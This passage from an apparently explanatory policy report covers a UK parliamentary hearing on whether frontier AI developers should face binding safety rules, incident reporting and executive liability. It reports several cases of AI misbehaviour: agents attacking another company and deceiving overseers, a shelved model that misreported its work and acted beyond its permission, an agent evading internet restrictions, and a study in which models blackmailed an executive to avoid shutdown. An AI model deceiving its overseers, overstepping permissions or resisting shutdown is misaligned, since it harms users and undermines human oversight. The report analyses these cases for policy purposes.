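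The bill that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 had a clearer rule. Its reportable incidents included a frontier model autonomously doing something no user had asked for, if this was evidence of a greater risk of very serious harm. Seven hundred agents attacking an uninvolved company would probably have qualified. The final version closely follows California's definitions, so it is uncertain in the same way, although its 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's.

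In Britain, only Hugging Face might have had to report anything. The Information Commissioner could have received Hugging Face's notice on 19 July, before OpenAI had established who was responsible. OpenAI had no duty under AI law to tell AISI or any other British authority, an issue Chi Onwurah had raised with the AI minister in September. The case would have been simple under the committee's wording, because three of its four examples apply. There was deception, a safeguard failed, and OpenAI's staff were hardly in control of their agents, since they found out a week later that the agents had attacked another company. There is no evidence of the fourth, replication.

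The public would not have learned of the attack sooner under any of these rules, because OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July, before any of the deadlines for AI developers. The authorities might have learned more, since the true number of attackers became known only with METR's report. A useful reporting law would therefore specify what a report must contain, such as how many agents took part, what they got into and whether the company can stop them, and would require the company to correct the report as it learns more.

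### Holding executives responsible

Shareholders pay when a company is fined, and American fines are small. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, 0.2% of the annual revenue at which its main duties begin. In asking about executives, the committee pointed to a different deterrent, a penalty for the person who approved the release.

British banking offers a well-developed version. After the financial crisis Parliament created the Senior Managers Regime, which came into force for banks in 2016 and later spread to most of the financial sector. A bank has to state in writing which senior manager is responsible for what, and a regulator must approve each of them. If something goes wrong, the regulator can punish a manager after proving that:

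1. the firm broke a rule
2. the manager was responsible for that part of the business at the time
3. the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

The closest parallel to a careless model launch is the failure at TSB in 2018, when the bank moved its customers to a new computer system and many could not get into their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised its main supplier properly. The fine was modest, but Abarca had to pay it himself, and others in similar jobs will have noticed.

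Applied to AI, this would mean that each company names the person who decides on releases. If the company then skipped a compulsory test or hid a bad result, a regulator could ask what that person had done to prevent it. As the first step in the list shows, this duty would work only alongside rules on testing or reporting, because executives could be held to account only if the company had broken a rule.

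British politicians and campaigners had already suggested milder versions. In June, a speaker in the House of Lords called for "AI responsible officers across business", according to the transcript published by Parallel Parliament (2026). Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* proposed a statutory duty on leaders to make a deliberate "go/no go" decision before they release or use a high-risk system, and a board member accountable for checks on AI and ethics. Companies already make such decisions. Fladgate reported that OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model at the end of September over safety concerns. A sign-off duty would also put a named person on record as having approved any release that went ahead.

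Nervous executives might refuse to approve anything, or avoid putting their doubts in writing. The requirement to take reasonable steps should help with both problems. It does not punish managers for every failure, and managers who can produce a record of careful testing are in a much better position than those who cannot.

A company might also nominate a scapegoat. Pip White, who runs Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, would be the natural person to name under a British law, but the people who decide whether to release Claude are presumably in San Francisco. Parliament could require the company to name whoever has that authority, wherever they live. A British regulator could do little to a California resident who ignored it, though it could penalise the company for having nobody suitable to name. The Online Safety Act of 2023 already contains a limited naming requirement. Ofcom, the communications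 regulator, can require an online service to name a senior manager responsible for answering Ofcom's demands for information, and that manager can be criminally liable if the company does not comply.

Which company is liable may matter more than which executive is. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that large developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which are often weaker and less able to spot the risks. It called for responsibility to rest with whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. For a hidden flaw in a frontier model, that is nearly always the developer. Personal liability for executives would be of little use if their companies could still use contracts to make customers pay for the damage.

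### A race to the bottom, and rules across borders

The committee's last published questions asked what stops competition between companies, or between countries, from driving safety standards down, and which international requirements should be compulsory. A company that spends an extra two months on testing may lose its customers to one that does not, and a country that requires the extra testing may lose the company. Mark Zuckerberg took the opposite view in September, Fladgate reported, arguing that AI companies already had strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. Companies do have a reason to avoid being known for a disaster, but they would bear only part of the harm and would collect most of the profit from being first.

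An international requirement could be a treaty, with inspectors and penalties, or a set of shared technical standards that each country enforces itself. A treaty would address the race between countries more directly, but it would take years and need the consent of an American president who had just dismissed the idea. Shared standards are less ambitious and more likely to happen. Countries could agree on how to test for hacking ability and what an incident report should include, then accept one another's results, so that a company would not have to repeat the same work in London, Brussels and Sacramento.

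In February, executives from Microsoft and Meta told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that they would welcome more consistent rules between countries. One of them, Rob Sherman, who was later Meta's witness before Byrne's committee, said Meta does not build separate models for different countries, Computer Weekly reported. A strict British rule could therefore improve a model for everyone, since making a safer one just for Britain would be inconvenient. Or the company might decide that the British market was not worth the trouble.

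Companies have withheld products over regulation before. In 2024 Meta said it would keep its new models for images and text out of the EU because the rules there were too unpredictable. Britain is a smaller market and would be easier to leave out, so this objection deserves more respect than campaigners usually give it. But a company has little reason to leave over a duty it already meets elsewhere. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all signed up to report serious incidents in Europe within days, and sending a copy to London would take very little extra work. Compulsory testing before release has no such precedent, so it carries a greater risk of delay or withdrawal, although the law is meant to cause some delay for models that really are dangerous.

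The remaining difficulty is that Britain would be regulating models built mostly abroad. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. Ofcom has already had trouble enforcing British rules against a foreign company. In October 2025 it fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering its requests for information. 4chan, which had already sued Ofcom in an American court, refused to pay.

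British regulators could enforce rules against the four companies much more easily than against 4chan. The companies had offices, staff and paying customers in Britain, and Google DeepMind had its headquarters in London. A regulator could fine the local subsidiary or forbid British businesses to buy the product. It could do neither to a Chinese developer that put an open-weight model on the internet and had no business in the country. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that Chinese companies were releasing more and more of these models, and that their low cost would probably help them spread. A British law could apply only to the firms that hosted or sold the models in Britain, so any duty the four companies accepted would bind them more tightly than some of their competitors.

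## What did the four companies tell MPs?

Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic told MPs that he wanted legally binding rules for the companies, and Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI wanted some binding rules, starting with a duty to report incidents. Owen Larter of Google DeepMind and Rob Sherman of Meta would not endorse either position, according to Infobae.

| Company | Witness | Answer on binding rules | Earlier position |
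|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lord Booth-Smith | Yes, because voluntary commitments are not enough | In September its chief executive asked governments to require outside evaluators |
| OpenAI | Tom Duff Gordon | Some, starting with incident reporting, plus an international convention | In September it asked for stricter British rules for the few most powerful developers |
| Google DeepMind | Owen Larter | Would not say yes, and gave standards as the priority | On 5 October Google backed a federal framework in the United States |
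| Meta | Rob Sherman | Would not say yes, and pointed to Britain's existing regulators | In February it praised the British approach |

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee scheduled only an hour for the companies, from 3pm until government officials were due at 4pm. If all four had answered all ten of Byrne's questions in that time, each answer could have lasted a minute and a half on average. MPs also asked them about what former employees had said on the previous panel.

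LBC and TVN24 quoted only the witnesses from Anthropic and OpenAI, so much less of what Larter and Sherman said reached the public. Byrne said the next day that the hearing had exposed "disarray among the tech giants" over the rules, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. That somewhat overstates their disagreement, since developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, according to the Society for Computers and Law's summary of the evidence. The companies disagreed about whether the law should play a part in deciding which models are unsafe.

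### Anthropic

Lord Booth-Smith gave the clearest answer of the four. Asked whether AI safety now needed a legal framework, he said the rules should be mandatory and voluntary commitments were not enough, Infobae reported. His answer was consistent with Dario Amodei's September essay, which called on governments to require every leading company to admit outside evaluators.

He was more defensive about testing. He told MPs that Anthropic had "rigorous" safety processes and said of its released models, "we think they are safe and we have mitigations in place". He added that the company was "learning a lot as we go" about how people used them. That remark does not contradict the others, but it makes them less reassuring, because a company still learning how people use its models cannot have tested them for every use.

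Lord Booth-Smith thought the most immediate risk was in cybersecurity. LBC quoted him as saying Mythos was finding "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a month". Software companies can repair a flaw once they know about it, but repairs take time, and an attacker with a similar model could find the same flaw before they finish. Booth-Smith also said AI could do real harm by helping people create biological or chemical weapons. Meanwhile, the head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, was giving his annual threat update. According to Infobae, he said biological weapons were the misuse of AI he gave most weight to.

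Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's testing for dangerous abilities, had given New York City Council more detail eight days earlier. He said the company had spent four years trying to quantify such risks and published its estimates of how likely certain threats were, according to ABC Color's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad ante el Concejo* (2026). He called independent evaluation one of the most important parts of the process.

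Anthropic gave up little by supporting mandatory rules that day, since the government had no bill for Lord Booth-Smith to accept or reject. Lloyd (2026), in *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, reported in September that the company was expected to start marketing its shares in mid-October at the earliest, and that the listing could be worth $2 trillion. A company about to seek investors' money has reason to look responsible. It also has reason to want its competitors bound by the promises it has made, though that motive is compatible with a sincere wish for safety.

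How Anthropic responds to specific requests is a better test of its support. It left AISI out of the testing of Mythos 5.1 six weeks before the hearing, though American policy probably explains that. In December it refused to show MPs the full METR report. Anthropic therefore seems to accept outside scrutiny in principle, but wants considerable control over who does it and what they see.

### OpenAI

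OpenAI had asked for a British law a month before the hearing. Duff Gordon said in September that the company supported stricter rules for the few developers that build the most powerful systems, including itself, and told Politico that the government should use the emerging political opportunity. Vanguardia's *OpenAI insta a los legisladores británicos a controlar la tecnología* reported both remarks, along with the company's condition that the law exempt start-ups working on weaker systems. OpenAI's position is close to what Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto.

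OpenAI also published a longer statement of what it wanted from national governments. According to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*, OpenAI called for independent assessments and for rules on when AI development should slow down or stop. It argued that standards set by democratic governments would be better than the current ones, which the leading companies mostly write for themselves.

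Duff Gordon was more cautious in front of MPs. He said some elements should be mandatory, starting with incident reporting, Infobae reported. He also supported an international convention, and said that relying entirely on voluntary commitments was not a good long-term plan for the most advanced models. He did not withdraw anything the company had said in September. But incident reporting is probably the easiest duty for a developer to accept, because it applies after something has gone wrong and cannot delay a launch. OpenAI had already agreed to it in Europe. Independent assessment and a rule on when to stop would burden developers far more, and he gave them less prominence before MPs, who could have held him to them.

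Morgan Dwyer, speaking for OpenAI, had similarly said under oath in New York that voluntary commitments and self-regulation were not enough. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked the companies to commit to not releasing any model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the company had not chosen. Dwyer replied that OpenAI would not release models it did not consider safe, ABC Color reported. She added that outside testers and the American and British governments contributed to its evaluations, and that it had delayed releases before and would do so again.

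Menin had asked whether an outsider's test could stop a release, and Dwyer answered that OpenAI's own judgement could. The developers' promise to MPs in London not to release unsafe models also relies on the companies' own judgement. No company would say that it releases models it believes are unsafe, so the promise is informative only if someone else can decide what "unsafe" means.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

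Duff Gordon cited the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra as evidence that OpenAI's own judgement could be trusted. The company had planned to launch the model in October but cancelled it at the end of September. "We found it didn't refuse enough, it hadn't progressed enough with alignment," he told MPs, according to LBC. He said the decision showed that OpenAI took safety seriously and was "not racing to the bottom", a phrase from Byrne's questions.

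The most detailed explanation of the decision came from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, in an interview with The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI had meant to put the model into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. It was better than earlier models at finishing long tasks without help. But in internal tests it did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways:

- **Deception.** It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done.
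- **Staying within its permission.** It went ahead with tasks without asking the user first, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when this could be unsafe. OpenAI calls this "scope authorization".

The model had improved on what the company calls "model laziness", a tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. In OpenAI's account to the newspaper, Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and preventing it from stopping at every obstacle. Researchers want both, but an agent that has learned to keep going when it meets a problem may treat a missing permission as another problem to get round, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had been very persistent.

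Duff Gordon's version is more favourable to the company than Jain's. He said that the model "hadn't progressed enough" with alignment, whereas Jain said that it had got worse. He also said that it "didn't refuse enough", which is hard to match to her account. In the industry, refusing normally means turning down a dangerous request, but she described a model that misreported its work and exceeded its instructions. He may have been summarising for an audience of politicians. Still, MPs who relied on his answer would have thought that safety had improved too slowly, when the newer and more capable model was less trustworthy than the older one.

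OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence of caution, because it was commercially costly. The company's annual developer conference, where it has often shown new products, was the next day. Anthropic launched a competing model, Sonnet 5.5, on the day the news came out, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Large developers seldom abandon a finished model for safety reasons, and no British or American law required OpenAI to do so.

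There are several reasons to discount it, though:

- **The faults were also commercial faults.** A business that pays for an agent does not want one that lies about its work or opens applications without permission. OpenAI might have held back such a product even if it cared only about sales. A harder test would be a model that pleases its customers but could help somebody to make a weapon.
- **OpenAI was under pressure.** Florida's attorney general had sued the company in June and was asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks. A US Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. Launching a model known to deceive its users that week would have been reckless even from a selfish point of view.
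- **OpenAI had other new products to sell.** It had launched GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna in September alone, as Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, pointed out. It also kept the underlying model to train further for later versions.
- **OpenAI marked its own work.** The company wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided that the model had failed. The press accounts of Jain's interview give no scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether it missed the standard narrowly or by a long way, or whether GPT-6 Astra had only just passed.

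Jain deserves some credit for candour, because the company could have blamed the delay on technical problems. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* also reported that OpenAI had paused the training of some of its most capable models while it strengthened their safeguards. The pause is arguably better evidence of caution than the cancelled launch, since it delays future products as well as the next one. But it followed an incident in which an agent got round restrictions on its internet access.

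Duff Gordon's example shows that OpenAI will sometimes stop a release when its own tests go badly, so competition does not always override safety concerns. The example is a weaker answer to the committee's question about compulsory testing, because a law would matter most at a company that went ahead with a release despite bad results.

### Google DeepMind

Infobae reported that MPs directly asked Larter whether he supported a mandatory legal framework, and he replied that his company's priority was to work on standards. Companies can follow standards voluntarily or because a law requires it, so he left the question unanswered.

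Google had been more forthcoming in New York. Alice Friend, its director of policy for AI and emerging technology, supported a "comprehensive" federal framework for the risks of AI, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). But she was talking to a city council that was considering its own rules, so her support for a federal law was partly a request that the city leave the matter to others. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chair, has called for international standards, as The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reported in December. Google tended to recommend rules made at a higher level than that of the politicians it was addressing. A company that sells the same model everywhere has a legitimate reason to prefer one set of rules to 50, but recommending higher-level rules also delays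 any regulation.

The best argument for Larter's caution is that the science is not ready. Friend told the New York hearing that there was no scientific basis rigorous enough for giving precise probabilities to certain catastrophic risks, according to ABC Color. If experts cannot agree on what counts as failing a test, a law that forbids the release of models that fail will lead to court disputes and do little for safety. Fixing a test in law could also lead companies to prepare for that test and leave more serious dangers unexamined.

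DeepMind also had more at stake in Britain than the other three companies because its headquarters are there. A badly designed British law would affect its staff and offices first, so it had reason to be careful about endorsing a law that nobody had drafted.

But Parliament can legislate before the measurements are perfect. It could require companies to let AISI test their models and leave the methods to AISI, which could revise them every few months. Incident reporting needs even less science, because a company can tell that its agent has broken into someone else's computer without calculating the probability of a catastrophe. Google had already accepted something similar by signing the EU's code of practice.

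Voluntary standards also depend on companies keeping their word. In 2025 a group of British politicians accused DeepMind of a breach of trust for its late publication of a safety report on its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). They believed that it had broken one of the safety pledges AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, and that AISI and other outside testers had checked the model. No one had the authority to decide whether the company had kept the pledge.

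### Meta

Sherman welcomed the fact that Britain already had regulators for individual sectors and so was not starting from scratch, Infobae reported. He had also praised Britain's approach eight months earlier, on 25 February, when he appeared before the Joint Committee on Human Rights as Meta's deputy chief privacy officer for policy. Asked whether the government's plan for AI struck the right balance between innovation and human rights, he called the British strategy "a really thoughtful and sensible approach" and in some respects "a global model", according to Computer Weekly. He also described AISI as "a global thought leader".

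Between the two hearings, there was a break-in at Hugging Face, and Meta admitted that one of its own models had got into outside systems. Neither event seems to have changed Meta's view of British law. Mark Zuckerberg's position in September, that companies already had strong reasons to be careful, was consistent with that view.

Its position has some merit. New rules on top of the sector regulators' own could leave companies answering to two authorities about the same product. Laws passed soon after a scare also tend to address the incident that prompted them. In autumn 2026, Parliament could easily have passed a law that dealt with AI agents escaping from tests but did little about the next problem.

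Meta had a particular reason to worry about rules on release, since it built much of its standing among developers on its open-weight Llama models. Researchers and small companies can study and adapt open-weight models without asking permission. A law that treated every irreversible release as suspect could make these models much harder to publish and leave users more dependent on companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which mostly sell access to their models without releasing the weights.

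Sherman's answer does not cover the attack on Hugging Face, because no sector regulator was responsible for the OpenAI agents that carried it out. Even for ordinary uses, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, to which Sherman had praised the British system, had concluded in September that the law was "patchy and confused" and that no single body coordinated the many regulators involved. His praise of AISI also supports having a law at least as much as not having one, because an institute so good at testing models would be more useful if companies could not turn it away.

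### What would a company do about a dangerous model?

MPs also asked what would happen if MI5, MI6, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ or AISI warned a company that one of its models was dangerous. According to TVN24, Duff Gordon said that OpenAI would check the warning at once and give it the highest priority, and that if the company controlled the model, it could stop deploying it, stop training it or decide not to release it. Lord Booth-Smith said that Anthropic would take a model off the market if any of the agencies presented convincing evidence. TVN24 did not report a similar promise from Google DeepMind or Meta.

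Anthropic's withdrawal of its Fable and Mythos models in June is good evidence that this is technically possible, but not that a company would do it voluntarily, because the US government had imposed restrictions on the models. The UK government had no power to do the same.

The promises would probably hold in an obvious emergency. If GCHQ could show that terrorists were using Claude to make a nerve agent, keeping it on sale would be a moral and commercial disaster for Anthropic. Doubtful cases are more worrying. Suppose AISI concluded that a model gave a modest but real advantage to an amateur trying to grow a dangerous virus, while the company, looking at the same evidence, believed its filters would catch nearly all such attempts. The product might be bringing in billions of dollars a year. Under Lord Booth-Smith's promise, Anthropic would decide whether the evidence was convincing, and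 he had just told MPs that its released models were safe because it had mitigations in place.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in its November report that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". A legal power would let a public authority decide in such cases. It would also help when the evidence is secret. MI5 might know from an informant that a group was misusing a model but be unable to show the company how it knew. A company that has promised to act on convincing evidence may not be convinced by MI5's word alone, but an order would not depend on convincing it. A court could review the evidence in private.

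The promises also depend on AISI's warnings. AISI cannot present evidence about a model it has never examined, and it had missed at least one that autumn. Because the promises are voluntary, the companies can also weaken them later. In July the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that the largest companies had already weakened important safety commitments while their models grew more powerful. It gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute wants stricter rules, so it is unlikely to grade generously.

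Both witnesses admitted that they could not always switch a model off, because other companies host some of their models. Large businesses often use the models through cloud companies such as Amazon, which offers Claude, and Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models. To switch off a model hosted this way, its developer would need the cloud company's cooperation. How quickly it got that cooperation would depend on their contract and on who was responsible for customers whose systems suddenly stopped working. TVN24 did not report either witness explaining what those contracts allow.

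OpenAI also could not recall the two open-weight models that it published in August 2025. Duff Gordon was honest about this, since he limited his promise to models that OpenAI controlled. But the promise is therefore weakest for the models that would be hardest to contain. MPs could partly close this gap by requiring cloud companies that operate in Britain to switch off dangerous models.

### Do the largest companies gain from regulation?

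TechRadar pointed out that a company with billions of dollars can afford expensive independent testing much more easily than a smaller one can. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore be asking for rules that they can meet and smaller competitors cannot. OpenAI's proposal to exempt start-ups is a good answer for small companies working on weaker models, which would pay nothing. But unless the state paid for the tests, an ambitious start-up that was about to catch up would have to pay for them just when it needed all its money for computing power.

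Large companies also have a more legitimate interest in regulation, since a rule that binds every competitor removes the commercial disadvantage of being careful. OpenAI made roughly this argument about Florida, where the attorney general wanted outside checks on its models alone. A spokesperson said the company would work with Florida and other states on policies that applied to the whole industry. The argument may be sincere, but OpenAI was also resisting in court an outside check of the kind it was recommending to governments.

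MPs could judge the companies' motives better by looking at which duties they support. Incident reporting costs a rich company almost nothing, but under liability rules, a company with more users and more money has more to lose when its model harms someone. Ya Libnan reported that in New York, Menin asked who should be legally responsible when a model causes serious financial loss or death, and was frustrated by the lack of direct answers. Friend said only that what is illegal without AI is still illegal with it. All four companies attended, including the two that told MPs eight days later that they wanted binding rules.

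## What did former employees and officials tell MPs?

At 2pm, before the companies gave evidence, MPs questioned four researchers who had left leading AI organisations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that "the risk tolerance across the industry is catastrophically high". At 4pm, after the companies had given evidence, MPs questioned three government officials, who confirmed that the government could not overrule a company that chose to take such risks.

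### The four researchers

- **Daniel Kokotajlo** left OpenAI in 2024. He is executive director of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop.
- **Steven Adler** worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, and is now co-founder and chief scientist of Guidelight AI Standards.
- **Geoffrey Irving** worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming AISI's chief scientist, so he was as much a former official as a former employee. He has since co-founded an organisation called Resolution.
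- **Aengus Lynch** appears in the official listing only as an AI researcher. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said it had heard from former Anthropic employees, and presumably meant him. He was the lead author of *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an Anthropic study in which AI models blackmailed an invented executive to stop him from shutting them down.

Kokotajlo and Adler gave the evidence that made the news. Koopman (2026), in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*, reported Kokotajlo's main argument that companies were building ever more powerful models without knowing how to control them. Kokotajlo said he had resigned because he came to believe that OpenAI "would not behave responsibly around the creation of this technology", meaning superintelligence.

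The phrase "catastrophically high" is not hard to defend if the danger is anywhere near as large as some people inside the companies think. In September, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, or roughly 1% a year. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, has long treated a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death as the most that an industry may impose on a member of the public. Hubinger's figure is about 100 times that. However, the comparison is only as good as his estimate, and safety regulators can usually base theirs on accident records and engineering studies.

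According to Koopman, MPs also heard from a former OpenAI researcher that an Anthropic employee had put the chance of AI plotting against humanity at 5%. Such figures show that some people building AI are worried, but they are poor evidence of how worried everyone else should be.

Neither Kokotajlo nor Adler had worked at OpenAI in almost two years, and Adler acknowledged that its internal culture might have changed since he left. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic had helped bring about the hearing, was not there, though he could have given MPs a much more recent account.

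### Pressure to keep quiet

Both men said OpenAI had discouraged them from speaking frankly. Kokotajlo told MPs he had felt pressure "to mince my words a bit" in public, and that the company had stopped some internal research and forecasts from being published. Adler described resistance to calling the technology "dangerous", and said that what people called it did not change whether it was dangerous.

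The Society for Computers and Law lists this commercial pressure first among the obstacles former employees described. It need not involve a threat. A researcher who writes that a product may be dangerous makes work harder for the colleagues who are selling it, raising money for it or lobbying against rules on it, and will usually know this before anyone complains.

Kokotajlo faced both of the other obstacles, contracts and money, when he left OpenAI. The company wanted him to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which goes further than a confidentiality agreement because it forbids even true criticism of the company based on public information. He refused, risking nearly $2 million of vested equity (shares or similar rights he had already earned). OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali,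 Ganz and Koch, 2026). AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, gives the same account of his refusal and the sum at stake in its case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". A public warning could also reduce the value of current employees' shares, which gives them another reason to stay silent.

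Some recent dismissals at OpenAI will not have encouraged employees to speak out. That autumn, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that OpenAI's witness in New York, Morgan Dwyer, said she did not know whether that was the reason, but that the company had "strong internal policies" against retaliating when employees report safety concerns. In January OpenAI had also dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her dismissal was unrelated to her objection and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in her case, and that everyone still at the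 company will have noticed her dismissal.

### What British whistleblowing law covers

Parliamentary privilege protects what a witness tells a committee, but not what an employee tells a regulator or a journalist. The 2024 letter complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, while the AI risks its signatories feared were not yet illegal. That fairly describes much American law, but British law is broader.

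The Employment Rights Act 1996, which Parliament extended to whistleblowers in 1998, forbids employers to sack or otherwise punish workers for making a "protected disclosure". The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of several kinds of problem, including crimes, breaches of legal duties and danger to anyone's health or safety. Such a danger counts even if it breaks no law or arises abroad. A Google DeepMind engineer in London who found that a model could help an amateur make a nerve agent would therefore have a good case for protection, even though Britain has no safety law for such models.

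The Act also cancels any agreement between a worker and an employer to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. A company could not enforce a non-disparagement agreement against that engineer for reporting the nerve agent problem, but it could still enforce it against more general criticism.

Warnings about superintelligence fit the Act less well. Health or safety must be "likely" to be endangered, and in *Kraus v Penna*, a case about redundancies, an appeal tribunal interpreted "likely" as more probable than not. On that reading, a 5% chance of disaster would not qualify. A lawyer for the whistleblower could answer that people are already in danger if there is a 5% chance that they will die. That seems right in ordinary English, but no tribunal is known to have decided the point for AI. The worker must also disclose facts, such as "the agents falsified their records on Tuesday",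 rather than what is mostly opinion, such as "this company is gambling with our lives".

Protection also depends on whom the worker tells. It is easiest to qualify by telling the employer. Workers can also qualify by telling a body on an official list, if they reasonably believe that what they say is substantially true and falls within that body's remit. MPs are on the list for any subject that another listed body covers. Britain has no regulator for frontier models, so the nearest fit may be the Health and Safety Executive, whose entry includes risks to the public from people's work. The conditions for going to the press are much stricter.

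Even a worker with a strong case can only go to a tribunal, usually after losing the job. Compensation has no upper limit, but a sacked employee must persuade the tribunal that the disclosure was the main reason for the dismissal, which can be hard if the employer has another plausible reason.

The largest gap is that someone who works abroad can normally use the Act only if the job has a strong connection with Great Britain. OpenAI employed Kokotajlo and Adler in the United States, so the Act would probably not have helped either of them. California's SB 53 now protects some people in their position, but only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. It protects them only if they report to certain people inside the company, the state's attorney general or the federal authorities, so it would not cover a letter to Liam Byrne.

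A US bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a breach of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger to public safety. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to speed its passage in late September, but Congress had not passed it as of November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

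Parliament cannot change American employment contracts, but it could create a confidential channel to officials who understand AI. Anyone in the world could use it, although foreign staff would do so at their own risk. A law on testing and incident reporting would also help workers in Britain, even if it didn't mention whistleblowers. Once a company has a legal duty to report a rogue agent, an employee who reveals that it failed to do so is disclosing a breach of a legal duty, and no longer has to argue about what "likely" means.

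### The officials

Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told MPs that AISI does not certify, approve or reject models. He acknowledged that it could not stop a company from releasing a model even if AISI thought it dangerous, Infobae reported. Cat Little, the most senior civil servant at the Cabinet Office, said when asked that the whole regime was voluntary for the moment. Alexandra Jones, responsible for science and innovation at the business department, appeared with them.

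Kanishka Narayan had conceded most of this in July, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights had reached the same conclusion in September. But de Zoete's remark about certification is still useful, because companies tend to cite AISI when defending a release, and if AISI does not approve models, those citations show only that it has looked at them. DeepMind cited AISI in 2025 over its late safety report, and Dwyer told New York's councillors that the British government contributed to OpenAI's evaluations.

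De Zoete had good reasons not to certify anything. Ministers had not defined how much risk was acceptable, so he had no official standard to apply. A certificate would also mislead customers as soon as the company changed its safeguards, and it could turn AISI into a scapegoat if an approved model later caused harm.

His answer makes it harder to rely on Lord Booth-Smith's promise to withdraw a model if AISI presented convincing evidence against it. By its director's account, AISI can supply evidence but does not give a verdict, so the company would have to decide for itself whether the results justified withdrawing the model.

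Byrne said the next day that senior officials had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act". He had reason to complain about the delay, but the three officials could hardly announce a policy that ministers had not yet chosen. Narayan, who could have said more, was not on the panel.

### MI5's warning on the same day

While the companies were giving evidence, the director general of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, was delivering his annual speech on threats to Britain at the agency's headquarters, a short distance away. He said MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. He was most worried about AI's potential "to change the stakes on existing or even new bioweapons", a misuse that had not happened yet.

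LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reported that he described two dangers when he took questions afterwards. The first was that AI could give fairly unsophisticated people the knowledge needed to obtain chemical, biological or radiological weapons, which many terrorists have wanted for the past 25 years but have found hard to get. The second was that AI might generate pathogens that nobody has seen before. An existing filter that blocks requests about known diseases could help with the first danger, but might well miss the second.

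McCallum also discussed the alignment problem, which he described as the prospect of facing something that can out-think people, something humanity has never experienced. He said it deserved "the serious attention it is getting, including in MI5". He announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre within MI5, which will work with the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre.

Byrne told Wired that two statements from different parts of government summed up Britain's position, Infobae reported. He said the head of MI5 was warning of extremely dangerous capabilities for bioterrorists while the Cabinet Office's top official admitted that the rules for AI were voluntary.

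The contrast is fair but incomplete. McCallum was concerned about what happens if guardrails fail, and the companies behind the leading commercial models have no duty to let AISI test theirs. But Byrne leaves out that making a biological weapon is already a serious crime, and that a compulsory test in Britain would do little about a Chinese open-weight model that a terrorist had downloaded. The new centre might notice such a model, but its assessment would not give anyone the power to remove it.

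### Which side do the documents support?

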